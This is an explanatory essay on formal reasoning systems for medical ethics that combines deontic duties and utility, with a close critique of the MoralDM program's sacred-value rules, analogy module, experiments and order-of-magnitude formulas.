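# Combining Moral Rules and Utility in Formal Reasoning Systems for Medical Ethics

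## Medical duties, sacred values and utility

Since the mid-2000s, computer scientists and philosophers have written programs that take in a description of a medical dilemma and recommend what to do. This work is part of a small field called machine ethics, and it draws on deontic rules and utility. A deontic rule states that an action is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, such as "do not treat a competent adult who refuses". Utility is a number for how good or bad an outcome is. A doctor who follows the rules and a doctor who adds up benefits will usually do the same thing. The programs differ mostly in how they handle cases where the two doctors would disagree.

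Utility is the easier of the two to program. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called JEREMY, which follows Jeremy Bentham's idea that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure. For each person affected, the user estimates how pleasant or unpleasant an action would be, from +2 to −2, and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers, adds the products for everyone involved and picks the action with the highest total. A treatment very likely to please the patient greatly and somewhat likely to upset a relative a little would score 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1. The arithmetic is simple, and a machine will do it more impartially than a person. But choosing the highest total can mean killing one person to save five, so Anderson and her colleagues, like most ethicists, rejected this approach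 as a complete theory.

### Prima facie duties and the four principles

They turned instead to the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross imagined someone who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Immanuel Kant had held that a duty such as keeping promises admits no exception in favour of a duty such as relieving distress. G. E. Moore had held that the only duty is to produce the most good. Ross thought that neither view matched what people actually believe. He argued that one should break the promise because relieving distress is more of a duty in those circumstances, not because doing so produces more good. To support this, he considered a case in which keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good. He would keep the promise without hesitation, whereas someone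 who only counted good would have no reason to prefer either.

Ross called such considerations prima facie duties, meaning that each holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand. He apologised for the Latin because it suggests a mere first impression, whereas the promise to the friend is a real moral fact about the situation even when the accident matters more. Anderson and her colleagues count seven duties on his list: fidelity to promises, reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Ross did not claim that the list was complete. He thought non-maleficence was generally more binding than beneficence, since we would not normally think it right to kill one person to keep another alive.

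Ross also thought that keeping a promise should normally come before benevolence. Both priorities allow exceptions, and he gave no formula for deciding a particular conflict. The agent has to study the situation until he forms the considered opinion ("it is never more") that one duty is the most pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) notes a tension here. Ross denied that there are general rules for comparing the stringency of duties, yet in the same paragraph he wrote of the "greatest balance" of prima facie rightness, which suggests quantities that one could in principle weigh. Anyone who programs Ross's theory has to decide which remark to follow.

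Medicine has its own, shorter list of duties, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed in their 1979 textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. It is still the standard way to teach medical ethics. Armitage (2024), in *Implications of Large Language Models for Clinical Practice*, summarises the four principles as prima facie obligations of equal importance. Beneficence requires doctors to act for the patient's benefit, and non-maleficence requires them to avoid causing harm. Respect for autonomy requires them to honour the patient's capacity to make independent decisions, free of pressure or coercion. Justice requires a fair distribution of benefits and costs between patients. All except respect for autonomy come from Ross's list.

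The list is hard to use because its four principles have equal standing. All four apply in every case, and *Principled effects*, a chapter on the textbook, explains that none naturally ranks above the others. So when beneficence and autonomy conflict, the list doesn't determine which should prevail. The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert raised this objection early on. In a passage that *Compassionate Principlism* reproduces, they complained that no moral theory ties the principles together, and that the principles therefore provide no "unified guide to action."

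Beauchamp conceded part of this. He called it manifestly false that the principles in conflict must themselves settle every conflict, since people can also turn to an external principle, a procedure, an authority, balancing, or specification. Specifying a principle means narrowing it into an instruction for a type of case. For example, "respect autonomy" might become "follow a refusal if the patient understood the consequences and nobody pressed him". Balancing means deciding which principle "carries more weight in the particular case", as the University of Washington's teaching page *Principles of Bioethics* puts it. *Principlism's Balancing Act* objects that both methods need an account of what is good for a human being, and that the four principles lack one.

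An experienced clinician may be able to work with this, but a program cannot, because every resource on Beauchamp's list comes from outside the four principles. The designer has to supply it as numbers, an ordering or a set of cases that ethicists have already decided. Anderson and her colleagues also saw a danger for people, because without a decision procedure anyone can justify whatever they feel like doing by declaring the duty that favours it to be the strongest.

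### A patient refuses an antibiotic

A dilemma that often appears in this literature concerns a competent adult who has an infection that will probably kill him and refuses an antibiotic that is almost certain to cure it. The health professional can accept his decision as final or try again to change his mind, but cannot force the drug on him. Anderson and her colleagues took their verdicts on this dilemma partly from *Deciding for Others* (1989), a book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock on who should make medical decisions and when.

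The patient refuses the drug because of an irrational fear of medication in one version, and because of long-standing religious beliefs that forbid it in the other. The infection and the drug are the same in both, so beneficence and non-maleficence equally support trying again to persuade him. But the ethicists say the professional should try again only with the frightened patient and should accept the religious patient's refusal, although he will probably die.

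The two decisions differ in how far each is the patient's own. On the account that Anderson and her colleagues use, a fully autonomous decision requires sufficient understanding of the illness and of what will happen without treatment. It must also be free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or a lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of drugs, or irrational fears and values that are likely to change. The fear is an internal constraint that a conversation might remove. The conviction that the man has held for most of his life is part of who he is, and the professional has to respect it because a patient should control what happens to his own body. *In the Literature* (2003), from the American Medical Association's ethics journal, similarly advises physicians to help patients overcome unrealistic fears and generally to respect a refusal that accords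 with a recognised belief, such as the refusal of blood transfusions.

The frightened patient still does not have to take the drug. Under English law, a patient with capacity has what *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and best Interests* describes as an "absolute" right to refuse, for rational reasons, irrational reasons or no reason. The ethicists' answer justifies only another conversation with the patient.

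The decision then depends on whether the refusal comes from fear or conviction, and on whether the patient is competent at all. Buchanan and Brock argue that the graver and more likely the harm from refusing, the better the patient's understanding and reasoning must be for the patient to count as competent. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, reply that competence is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding when doctors may overrule a refusal. Religious belief causes a further difficulty, because the English test of capacity requires, among other things, that the patient be able to weigh the relevant information, and a believer may regard the matter as not open to weighing. *Faith, ethics and Section 63 of the Mental Health Act 1983* describes how a judge handled this problem in the case of RC, a patient who refused blood products. The judge put little emphasis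 on the fact that RC's faith prevented any weighing of a transfusion's advantages, since otherwise an "iron tenet of an accepted religion" would cast doubt on the believer's capacity. He found that RC had full capacity to refuse.

### Sacred values and absolute rules

Psychologists call commitments like RC's sacred values. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats as having infinite or transcendental significance, which rules out comparing it with ordinary goods or trading it for them. This refusal differs from the difficulty of comparing apples with oranges, which shoppers manage every day. Other people think that someone who puts a price on a friendship or a child has already failed as a friend or a parent, even if he then turns the money down.

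In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca (1997) had studied the same thing under another name. A protected value is one that resists trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. They proposed that such values come from deontological rules, which concern actions rather than their results, and that people care about their own part in a transaction as well as its consequences. This would explain why people are insensitive to quantity, since a rule against an act is broken whether the damage is large or small. It would also explain why they care more about whether they do the forbidden thing themselves than about how often it happens in the world.

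A sacred value is different from a morally absolute rule, though the two are easy to confuse. A survey could establish that a community refuses to trade some value, but not that a rule has no exceptions, because that is a claim about what is right. The refusal is also not always as firm as it sounds. Tetlock and colleagues stress that they are describing what people declare, and that people's choices may contradict it. Later experimenters found that subjects were less inclined to insist on such values when the violation was small or improbable.

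The religious patient in the antibiotic case holds obedience as a sacred value and will not trade it for survival. His doctor need not share that value, and the doctor's own rule about respecting refusals could be absolute or have exceptions, whatever the patient believes. The difference between sacred values and medical duties also affects what a program has to get right. In *Order of Magnitude Reasoning in Modeling Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues present MoralDM as a model of human judgment. It becomes less sensitive to utilities when a case involves a sacred value, and it succeeds if its answers match those of the people it models. A program that advises clinicians needs a rule that is worth following, and the fact that many people accept a rule is weak evidence that it is.

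### Ways of combining a rule with utility

There are five main ways to combine a rule and a utility in one calculation, which can be compared using the religious version of the case with invented numbers. The rule is "do not press a patient whose refusal is fully autonomous". Accepting the refusal follows the rule (+1 for respect for autonomy), and trying again breaks it (−1). Survival has a utility of 100 and death has a utility of 0. Suppose that the patient has a 10% chance of surviving untreated, that the drug always works, and that another conversation has a one in three chance of persuading him to take it. Accepting then has a utility of 10, and trying again has a utility of 100 × 1/3 + 10 × 2/3 = 40.

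| | Accept the refusal | Try again | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | +1 | −1 | |
| Utility | 10 | 40 | |
| Hard constraint | stays in | removed | Accept |
| Lexical priority | better on the rule | worse on the rule | Accept |
| Weighted sum (10 × autonomy + utility) | 20 | 30 | Try again |
| Threshold (a breach must gain at least 50) | keeps the rule | gains only 30 | Accept |
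| Obligation defined by utility | 10 | 40 | Try again |

A hard constraint removes actions from consideration before the program compares utilities, so no benefit, however large, can bring them back. The philosopher Joseph Raz offered a way to reconcile this kind of exclusion with the view that all reasons have finite weight, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. People who are in a poor position to weigh reasons, such as an exhausted investor, will do better on balance by refusing to act on certain reasons at all. Doctors who are sure that they know a patient's interests may be in that position. In the English case of Ms B, the health-care team believed that she would come to value her life again if they kept her alive. The court accepted that the team was acting in good faith but upheld her refusal of treatment.

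Lexical priority is an ordering in which a lower consideration counts only when the higher ones are tied, just as words in a dictionary are sorted by their second letter only when their first letters match. It gives the same answer as a hard constraint unless every action breaks a rule. This happens if we add a second rule of equal rank, "do not give up on a patient whom a drug would save", because each action then breaks one of the two rules. A hard constraint rules out both actions and leaves the program with nothing to recommend, while lexical priority treats them as tied and chooses the one with higher utility, which is to try again.

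The weighted sum multiplies each duty's satisfaction by a weight and adds the results. With a weight of 10 on autonomy, trying again wins by 30 to 20. With a weight of 20, it loses by 20 to 30. The verdict flips at 15, so it depends on a weight that somebody has to choose. Any fixed weight may also be wrong, because a consideration that matters a great deal in one case may matter less, or differently, in combination with others. The philosopher Shelly Kagan called ignoring this the additive fallacy. Anderson and colleagues likewise concluded that linear weights could not adequately capture how duties relate to each other.

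A threshold is a level of benefit, harm or probability at which a rule's verdict changes. Here the rule holds because breaking it would gain only 30 and the threshold is 50; with a threshold of 25, the rule would be overridden. Philosophers call the general position threshold deontology. Ross came close to it when he wrote that benevolence overrides a promise only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, although on his view the threshold rises with the seriousness of the promise. With only two actions, as here, a weight of 10 has the same effect as a threshold of 20, so the two rows of the table disagree only because of the numbers chosen. With more actions, the methods themselves differ. Once the gain passes a threshold, the rule no longer applies and the program can pick the most beneficial action even if it is also the most intrusive, whereas a weighted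 sum still subtracts for every degree of intrusion.

The last method has no independent rule. It defines the obligatory action as the one with the highest utility, so "the professional ought to try again" means only that trying again has a higher utility (40) than accepting the patient's refusal (10). The program can still reason in terms of obligation and permission, so a reader of its output may not notice that respect for the patient's refusal did not affect the result. A designer who wants it to count has to include it in the utilities. For example, subtracting 40 for pressing a man to act against his faith lowers the utility of trying again to 0, which makes it obligatory to accept his refusal.

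## MoralDM: checking for sacred values before comparing utilities

MoralDM contains both a deontic rule and a utility calculation, and it uses a threshold to determine which one decides a case. Its designers, a group at Northwestern University, wanted to reproduce ordinary people's answers to moral dilemmas. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes the complete program. MoralDM was not a medical system and does not address consent or a doctor's duties, but its designers published every step from the story to the verdict, including parts of the code, so a reader can see exactly where the rule enters the calculation.

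The main example comes from the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron. During a famine in Africa, a convoy of food trucks is on its way to a refugee camp. You learn that a second camp has even more refugees. If you send the convoy there instead, you will save 1,000 people, but 100 people in the first camp will die. Redirecting the convoy would save more lives overall, yet 63% of participants left it on its route, according to *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision Making* (2011), a later book chapter on the program.

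Psychologists call this pattern omission bias, a preference for letting harm happen over causing equal or smaller harm by acting. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected Values and Omission Bias*, found that it was associated with protected values, their term for sacred ones. In another of their dilemmas, a dam threatens 20 species of fish with extinction. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 species downstream. Participants say whether they would open the dam, and then give the largest number of downstream extinctions they would accept to save the 20 species. Dividing that number by 20 gives a score, with lower scores indicating stronger omission bias. Someone who would accept 18 extinctions scores 0.9, and someone who refuses to cause even one scores 0. Participants also say whether causing the extinction of fish species could ever be acceptable.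 Those who answer that no benefit could justify it hold a protected value, and they tended to have lower scores.

MoralDM copies both the lower sensitivity to numbers and the preference for inaction.

### From the story to a decision

A person first rewrites the story in simplified English, because no program in 2008 could reliably turn unrestricted English into logic (language models now do some of this work). The rewritten convoy story has four short sentences. It omits a remark that aeroplanes are unavailable and states outright that 1,000 people in the second camp will die. It also says that the order "will cause" the 100 deaths, where the original says only that these people die "as a result". These changes are small, but MoralDM's verdict depends on which deaths follow from which choice, and the person rewriting the story has already decided part of that.

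Language software called EA NLU then translates the sentences into predicate calculus, a logical notation for stating what things are and how they relate. The order becomes an act that "you" perform and the convoy receives. The people in the first camp become a set with 100 members, and the order causes a "dying" event that affects every member. If a sentence is ambiguous, for instance because of the word "in", the experimenter picks a reading from a menu. Because the text includes the statement that you can save people by giving an order, the software infers a choice between the order and inaction, and it records the 1,000 deaths as a consequence of inaction.

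The designers used EA NLU to reduce tailorability, the risk that researchers who encode a case by hand will choose whatever symbols make their program give the right answer, perhaps without noticing. Several other projects also used EA NLU. Much of the vocabulary came from ResearchCyc, a ready-made collection of facts about everyday objects and events that nobody had compiled with the convoy in mind. MoralDM used 1.2 million of these facts.

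The program next checks for sacred values. Dehghani's (2009) doctoral thesis, *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, prints the program's list of ten. Most entries pair a type of victim with a type of harm, such as a person dying, a medical patient dying, a fish species going extinct, a forest losing its trees or a factory worker losing a job. The program finds the consequences of each choice and looks up whom or what they affect. In the convoy case, it finds that people die, which is on the list. Some entries raise the issue of tailorability again, because the fish, the forest and the factory workers all come from dilemmas in the test set.

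The program then compares utilities. It scores each choice by subtracting the number of people who die from the number saved. Sending the convoy scores 1,000 − 100 = 900, and inaction scores −900. The program uses an order-of-magnitude comparison to determine whether the two scores are close or far apart. Normally, 900 and −900 would count as far apart, but a sacred value loosens the comparison so that they count as close. Because a sacred value is at stake and the scores count as close, the program chooses inaction, as most of the participants did.

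### The three decision methods

The rules that produce this decision make up MoralDM's first-principles module. Its three methods are designed so that at most one gives an answer for a given case.

| Sacred value involved? | Difference between utilities | Method | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | Utilitarian | Highest utility |
| Yes | Less than an order of magnitude | Pure-deontological | The option that does not violate the sacred value |
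| Yes | An order of magnitude | Utilitarian-deontological | Highest utility |

Only the pure-deontological method can choose an option with lower utility. A large enough difference in utility overrides a sacred value, so the value is not a hard constraint. This makes MoralDM a form of threshold deontology, although people who hold a sacred value usually deny that any threshold exists. A companion paper, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), *MoralDM*, describes the same behaviour as two modes, with one utilitarian mode covering both situations in which MoralDM chooses the option with the highest utility.

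The description of the pure-deontological method doesn't quite fit the convoy case, because both options violate the sacred value. Diverting the trucks leads to 100 deaths, and not diverting them leads to 1,000. When a sacred value is at stake and the utilities are not far apart, the code in Dehghani's thesis returns inaction without comparing the two violations.

The thesis also includes the program's record of a similar case, in which a government office can move financial support from a factory with 50 workers to one with 500. The record lists both options as involving a sacred value and gives inaction as the answer. So the program's rule is closer to "if something sacred is at stake, do nothing" than to "do not kill". These rules are very different in medicine, because a doctor can breach a duty as clearly by doing nothing as by acting.

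### Deciding by analogy

An analogy module works in parallel with the rules. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a model of how people draw analogies, to compare the new case with every case the program has already solved. The engine lines up two descriptions and gives more weight to shared relations, such as one event causing another, than to shared objects. It then fills gaps in the new case with material from the old one, including the decision.

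MoralDM can resolve the convoy case by analogy with a dilemma about road safety. In that dilemma, a programme saves 50 lives a year in one area. Moving its money to another area would save 200 lives, but the 50 would then die. The convoy case involves trucks and refugees rather than road funding, but in both cases moving a resource saves a larger group and causes deaths in a smaller one. MoralDM had already chosen inaction in the road safety case, so the module suggests inaction for the convoy.

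The module accepts an analogy only if the similarity score exceeds 0.45 and the utilities stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation in both cases. Dehghani chose this threshold by trying several values on four dilemmas drawn at random from the test set, so the module was partly tuned to the test. When several old cases qualify, the module picks the option that most of them support and breaks ties by average similarity. If no case qualifies, it gives no answer.

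If both modules give the same answer, or only one gives an answer, MoralDM uses that answer. When they disagree, the 2008 version follows the first-principles module. Dehghani's thesis changed this so that an old case overrides the rules if it resembles the new one closely enough. In a hospital, an ethics committee's decision about one patient could then override a rule on refusing treatment if the next patient's case looked similar enough.

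### The three experiments

Dehghani and colleagues first ran MoralDM on eight dilemmas from two psychology studies and counted an answer as correct if it matched the participants' choice. MoralDM got all eight right, as did the first-principles module alone. The analogy module got five right. It had no solved cases to draw on for the first dilemma, and it found no suitable match for two others with a different causal structure.

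This result is weaker evidence for MoralDM's method than it seems, because the designers report that people chose the option with lower utility in all eight dilemmas. A program that always chose that option would also score eight out of eight, without any logic, analogies or list of sacred values. The paper reports p < 0.005, which fits the 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight right by tossing a coin, but random guessing is too weak a baseline. All the dilemmas also involved sacred values. The researchers would have needed some dilemmas without them, in which people choose the option with higher utility, to test whether checking for sacred values makes any difference.

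Dehghani and colleagues provide better evidence in the companion paper, where they tested MoralDM on four dilemmas by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich. In one, a bomb in a restaurant threatens to kill nine guests. You could throw the bomb onto the patio or throw a guest onto the bomb, and either would kill one guest. Because both options are actions with the same death toll, neither "do nothing" nor "pick the lower utility" can decide between them. People were more willing to throw the bomb. MoralDM's choices matched people's on all four dilemmas, though four is a small sample.

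It is also unclear how the program did this. MoralDM adjusts its comparison of utilities according to how an action causes harm, but one 2008 paper states that indirect harm makes the program more sensitive to numbers, and the other states that it makes the program less sensitive.

The next experiment in the main paper used all 12 dilemmas from a study by Ritov and Baron, on subjects ranging from nature reserves to Israeli settlements. MoralDM matched the participants on 11, while its first-principles rules alone matched them on 8. The rules failed on the settlements dilemma because nothing in the program identified the land as sacred to Israelis, but the analogy module solved it by comparison with a dilemma about a nature reserve. The designers took this as support for combining the two modules. However, the analogy module alone also matched the participants on 11, so the rules did not raise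 the total, although MoralDM needs them to solve its first cases.

EA NLU could not translate eight of the twelve dilemmas, so the researchers encoded those by hand. Those eight therefore lacked the protection against tailorability that the software was meant to provide.

Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, a later extension of MoralDM, acknowledge another problem. Outside the eight dilemmas they chose for their tests, the right answer in the collection was always to do nothing, so a system could do well by chance. This matters most for the analogy module, because even a poor analogy produces the correct answer if every stored case ends in inaction.

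The third experiment tested whether the analogy module improves as it gains cases. Dehghani and colleagues took the eight solved dilemmas from the first experiment, built all 254 possible libraries of one to seven dilemmas, and tested the module with each library on the remaining dilemmas. Correct answers rose steadily with library size (r = 0.97), and the module left dilemmas unanswered less often. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change was not statistically significant.

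All 254 libraries are combinations of the same eight dilemmas, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the module would handle new kinds of case. With seven dilemmas in the library, only eight tests are possible, so the 25% error rate represents two wrong answers. The results would be mixed for a medical adviser, because the module came to answer more often without becoming less likely to be wrong, and a clinician can recognise a missing answer more easily than a wrong one.

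### When a sacred value makes people count

The evidence that sacred values make people less sensitive to quantity is more complicated than the program allows.

In one experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, participants judged a hospital administrator who had to decide whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. They condemned him if he kept the money. They also thought less of him if he saved the boy after long deliberation than if he did so at once. When he had to choose between two dying boys, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. The convoy dilemma also sets lives against lives, but MoralDM does not distinguish such choices from those between a life and money. It checks only whether something sacred is at stake, not whether the alternative is sacred too.

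Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, showed that the way a question is asked can reverse the effect. They gave 74 students the dilemmas about the convoy, the dam and a forest. Half named the largest loss at which they would still act, as in Ritov and Baron's format. The other half answered a series of yes-or-no questions about whether they would act if doing so caused 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the harm it prevented. Students with more protected values were less sensitive to quantity in the first group (r = −0.57) but more sensitive in the second (r = 0.38).

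For the convoy alone, the difference was not reliable in either group. So many of the students treated human life as a protected value that few others remained for comparison.

Bartels and Medin's explanation is that a single question draws attention to whether one should act at all, while a series of questions implies that some trade-off is acceptable and only its terms need to be settled. In their analogy, the owner of an heirloom may refuse to sell it at any price, but once she has decided to sell, the same respect for the object makes her hold out for the best offer. MoralDM's designers cite this study, but the program's comparison takes only the sacred values and the causal structure of a case as inputs. It always treats a sacred value as a reason to be less sensitive to outcomes, so it models only the answers people give to a single question.

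The link with inaction is also in dispute. Tanner and Medin (2004) gave people environmental dilemmas and found that protected values were associated with a preference for acting, because participants felt obliged to protect what they valued. Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, review several such challenges, including the suggestion that people sometimes favour whatever is normal. In *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments* (2009), they replicate the original correlation and argue that absolute values against omissions are relatively rare. People can always obey an absolute ban on killing by refraining, whereas an absolute ban on letting people die could create endless obligations.

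Dehghani found a clear exception in Iran. When 270 students there answered four of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, those with sacred values mostly chose inaction in the cases about the forest (89%) and the factory (85%). But 67% of the students held human life to be sacred, and 79% of those chose to divert the convoy. Many said that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one is justified. MoralDM attributes the same sacred value to people, but it uses that value to select inaction.

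Dehghani responded by adding a rule for cultures that honour sacrifice. If a sacred value is at stake and one option sacrifices some lives to save a greater number, the program chooses that option. With this rule, MoralDM matched the majority of the Iranian students on all four dilemmas. But Dehghani also reports that in the other three dilemmas most of the students held no sacred value and reasoned by costs and benefits. A program that always chose the option with the highest utility would also have matched the majority on all four. The new rule may describe the students' reasons better, but we can't tell from these dilemmas. Dehghani also wrote the rule after seeing the students' answers.

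### Learning from generalised cases

Blass and Forbus tried to fix two weaknesses in the analogy module. Comparing a new case with every old one becomes impractical as the number of cases grows, and two similar cases can require opposite answers. For example, people generally accept throwing the bomb onto the patio but reject throwing a guest onto the bomb, although the two stories are almost identical.

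Their version uses rules only to prepare the facts, such as whether a choice violates a protected value, how many people it affects, whether it is an action, and whether the harm it does is a means of preventing the greater harm or a side effect. It then decides entirely by analogy. It merges similar cases into generalisations instead of keeping each one separate, and details that few of the cases share, such as a bomb or a trolley, gradually lose their influence.

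The test used eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs. In each pair, people accepted the action in one dilemma and rejected it in the other, so always answering "do nothing" would have been right only half the time. The program that used generalisations did as well as an exhaustive search of all stored cases, and it answered every dilemma correctly when it had learned from the other seven. The version that kept cases separate reached nearly 100% accuracy with four stored cases but fell to 75% with seven. In the supplement to the paper, Blass and Forbus explain that a larger library can contain more cases that are similar but misleading, which keep the program from retrieving the useful match.

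This test is fairer than the 2008 tests, though still very small. A new consistency check rejects any suggestion that contradicts a known fact about the case, so the program could fail only by giving no answer. Blass and Forbus also report that the program outperformed the original MoralDM, which never got above 75%. That comparison is hard to interpret because they treat the two sets of eight dilemmas as identical, while the 2008 paper drew its eight from two different studies.

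They emphasise that the program followed the principle of double effect although no one had stated it. This principle can permit harm as a side effect of preventing something worse, but not as the means of preventing it. The program learned how to use this distinction, but its designers had supplied it in one of the prepared facts, which records whether the harm was a means. The dilemmas in each pair differ in that fact.

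### Lay judgment as a guide for clinicians

Dehghani's thesis models average people rather than ethical experts. Yet one reason it gives for the research is that robots are arriving in medicine and the military and must make "morally correct judgments". The Iranian students diverted the convoy and most of Ritov and Baron's participants did not, so a program that matches one group will not match the other.

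Omission bias shows what could go wrong if a medical program copied lay judgment. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, found that people hesitated to vaccinate a hypothetical child when the vaccine itself could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to kill. They were more reluctant when they learned that only children in a certain risk group could die from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same and no test could identify the children in that group. A program that accurately modeled these people would advise against the vaccine, and more children would die if doctors followed its advice.

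Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) argue that people often apply the distinction between acts and omissions where it doesn't belong. They compare this to a student who learns to find the area of a parallelogram by multiplying base by height and then does the same with a trapezoid. They add that the distinction may appeal to people because it limits their responsibility for others.

The distinction between acting and not acting is still useful. A surgeon must not kill one patient so that the organs can save five, and a program that prefers inaction would get that case right. But it would refuse the vaccine for the same reason. Someone has to decide when the preference is sound and when it is a mistake. Survey answers can't settle this, because people give the same answers in both kinds of case.

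Lay judgments can also change with details that should make no difference. Ritov and Garcia (2022), in *Ventilator allocations*, asked people whether they would reassign a ventilator from an older patient to a younger one, which should save more years of life. Participants were less willing to do so when they knew the patients' names. People may reasonably disagree about whether age should count, but it is hard to see why knowing the patients' names should change the answer. A model that reproduced these choices would treat the names as morally relevant.

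Blass and Forbus suggest that a machine should follow the moral views of its owner. If a self-driving car must either hit a child or go off a cliff and kill its passenger, they think it should do what the passenger would have done. This is difficult to apply in a hospital, where the patient, the doctor and the institution may all disagree and none of them owns the decision as a passenger might. A model of lay judgment could still help a hospital predict which policies the public will find offensive. Public offense is a reason to explain a policy carefully, or perhaps to reconsider it, but it doesn't determine what a doctor should do.

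In the antibiotic case, an encoding that records only actions, deaths and lives saved would be identical for the religious patient and the frightened one. None of MoralDM's published rules depends on why a patient refuses. Before the program could advise anyone, a designer would have to add a rule that distinguishes conviction from fear, and would need judgments from people who had thought about the difference.

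## Comparing utilities by order of magnitude

When a sacred value is at stake, MoralDM chooses the option with the higher utility only if the two utilities are an order of magnitude apart. How it measures that distance determines when utility overrides the rule. The method comes from engineering, where Olivier Raiman, Philippe Dague and others wrote programs in the 1980s and 1990s to reason about machines whose exact measurements were unknown.

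### From a coarse balance to numbers

Raiman compared this kind of reasoning to weighing things on a coarse balance. If two men of about the same weight sit on either side, dropping a coin into one man's pocket will not tip it. The balance shows that the men weigh about the same and that the coin makes no difference, but not which man is slightly heavier. Raiman's system, FOG (1986), expressed this with three relations between quantities: close to, comparable to, and negligible beside. FOG had 32 inference rules, which a program called DEDALE used to find faults in electronic circuits whose currents engineers could not observe directly.

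Dague (1993), in *Numeric Reasoning with Relative Orders of Magnitude*, describes several problems with FOG. It could not express gradual change, so a pair of quantities jumped from one relation to the next. It also could not take in measured numbers, and DEDALE's programmers had to improvise a form of Ohm's law. A later system, O(M), described in *Reasoning with Orders of Magnitude and Approximate Relations* (Mavrovouniotis and Stephanopoulos, 1987), had a strict mode with exact inferences and a heuristic mode that was bolder and more human-like but sometimes wrong. Dague noted that the heuristic mode guaranteed a correct result for only one step of reasoning.

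Dague first built ROM(K), a system of 15 axioms that added a fourth relation, "distant from". Two quantities are distant if the difference between them is comparable to one of them. One quantity is negligible compared with another if adding it to the second gives a result close to the second. The axioms also imply that comparable quantities have the same sign, so a gain and a loss are never comparable, even if they are the same size.

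ROM(K) still contained no numbers. Dague showed why this was a problem with the example of a heat exchanger, in which a hot stream warms a cold one. The rules produced five conclusions about its temperatures and flow rates. When he defined the relations numerically, with "close" meaning a difference of at most 10%, for example, only one of the five conclusions held in practice. Two supposedly close quantities could differ by almost 30%, and a supposedly negligible quantity could be half the size of the one it was compared with.

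The errors came from chaining the rules. If A is within 10% of B, and B is within 10% of C, then A and C can differ by 19%. In general, differences of k and k′ combine to give k + k′ − kk′. After ten steps of 10% each, the difference can reach 65%.

Dague's next system, ROM(R), works with real numbers and calculates this loss of precision at every step. The user chooses two numbers, k1 and k2, where k1 ≤ k2 ≤ 1/2. Dague chose 0.1 and 0.2 for the heat exchanger. The table applies these values to the number 100.

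| Relation to 100 | Condition | Numbers that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Close | Differs by at most 10% of the larger number | 90 to 111 |
| Comparable | Differs by at most 80% of the larger number | 20 to 500 |
| Distant | Differs by at least 20% of the larger number | 80 or less, 125 or more |
| Negligible | At most 10% of 100, ignoring its sign | −10 to 10 |

The relations overlap. For example, 50 is both comparable to 100 and distant from it, while 85 is comparable to 100 but neither close to it nor distant from it. This lets ROM(R) describe a gradual change from one order of magnitude to another. Its conclusions about the heat exchanger were all correct, though some were vague. It placed the ratio of the two flow rates between 0.45 and 2.22, but the exact limits were 0.83 and 1.56.

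### MoralDM's single parameter

Dehghani and colleagues thought that one parameter and three relations were more plausible for moral judgment, so they replaced k1 and k2 with a single number, k, between 0 and 1. For two utilities A and B, the rules are:

- A is close to B if |A − B| ≤ k × max(|A|, |B|).
- B is "greater than" A if |A| ≤ k × |B|.
- A is distant from B if |A − B| > k × max(|A|, |B|).

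The vertical bars mean the sign is ignored, and "max" picks the larger number. A higher k makes more pairs count as close, so the program becomes less sensitive to quantity. The rule for "greater than" is the one Dague used for "negligible". With k at 0.1, 100 counts as greater than 5 but not as greater than 50.

Dague (1988) observed that this simplification, using the same scale for both purposes, removes the ability to express smooth changes. MoralDM classes every pair of utilities as either "close" or "distant", so a small change in k can switch the program from following its rule to maximising utility.

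MoralDM calculates k from the two utilities, a and b, instead of using a fixed value. It sets k = 1 − |a/b|, which is meant to put the utilities on the border between close and distant. The smaller utility has to be a, since otherwise k would be negative. It then calculates a modifier, ε, which is k/(1 − k) when k is below one half and (1 − k)/k otherwise. If the case involves a sacred value, MoralDM raises k to k + ε, which should make the utilities count as close. If not, it lowers k to k − ε, which should make them count as distant.

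The formula for ε comes from ROM(K), where a parameter of the same name corresponds to k1/k2. MoralDM's scale has boundaries at k and 1 − k, and ε is the smaller of these divided by the larger. ε is 0 when the two utilities are equal, rises to 1 when one is twice the other, and falls back towards 0 as they move further apart. Dehghani and colleagues give no psychological reason why a sacred value should have its largest effect on k when one utility is twice the other.

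### What the formulas give

In the convoy dilemma, the utilities are 900 and −900. If we ignore the sign, a/b is 1, so k is 0. The formula gives ε = 0/(1 − 0) = 0, but Dehghani and colleagues print ε = 1 in both papers that set out the formulas. They add this to k, get 1, and report that the two utilities are close.

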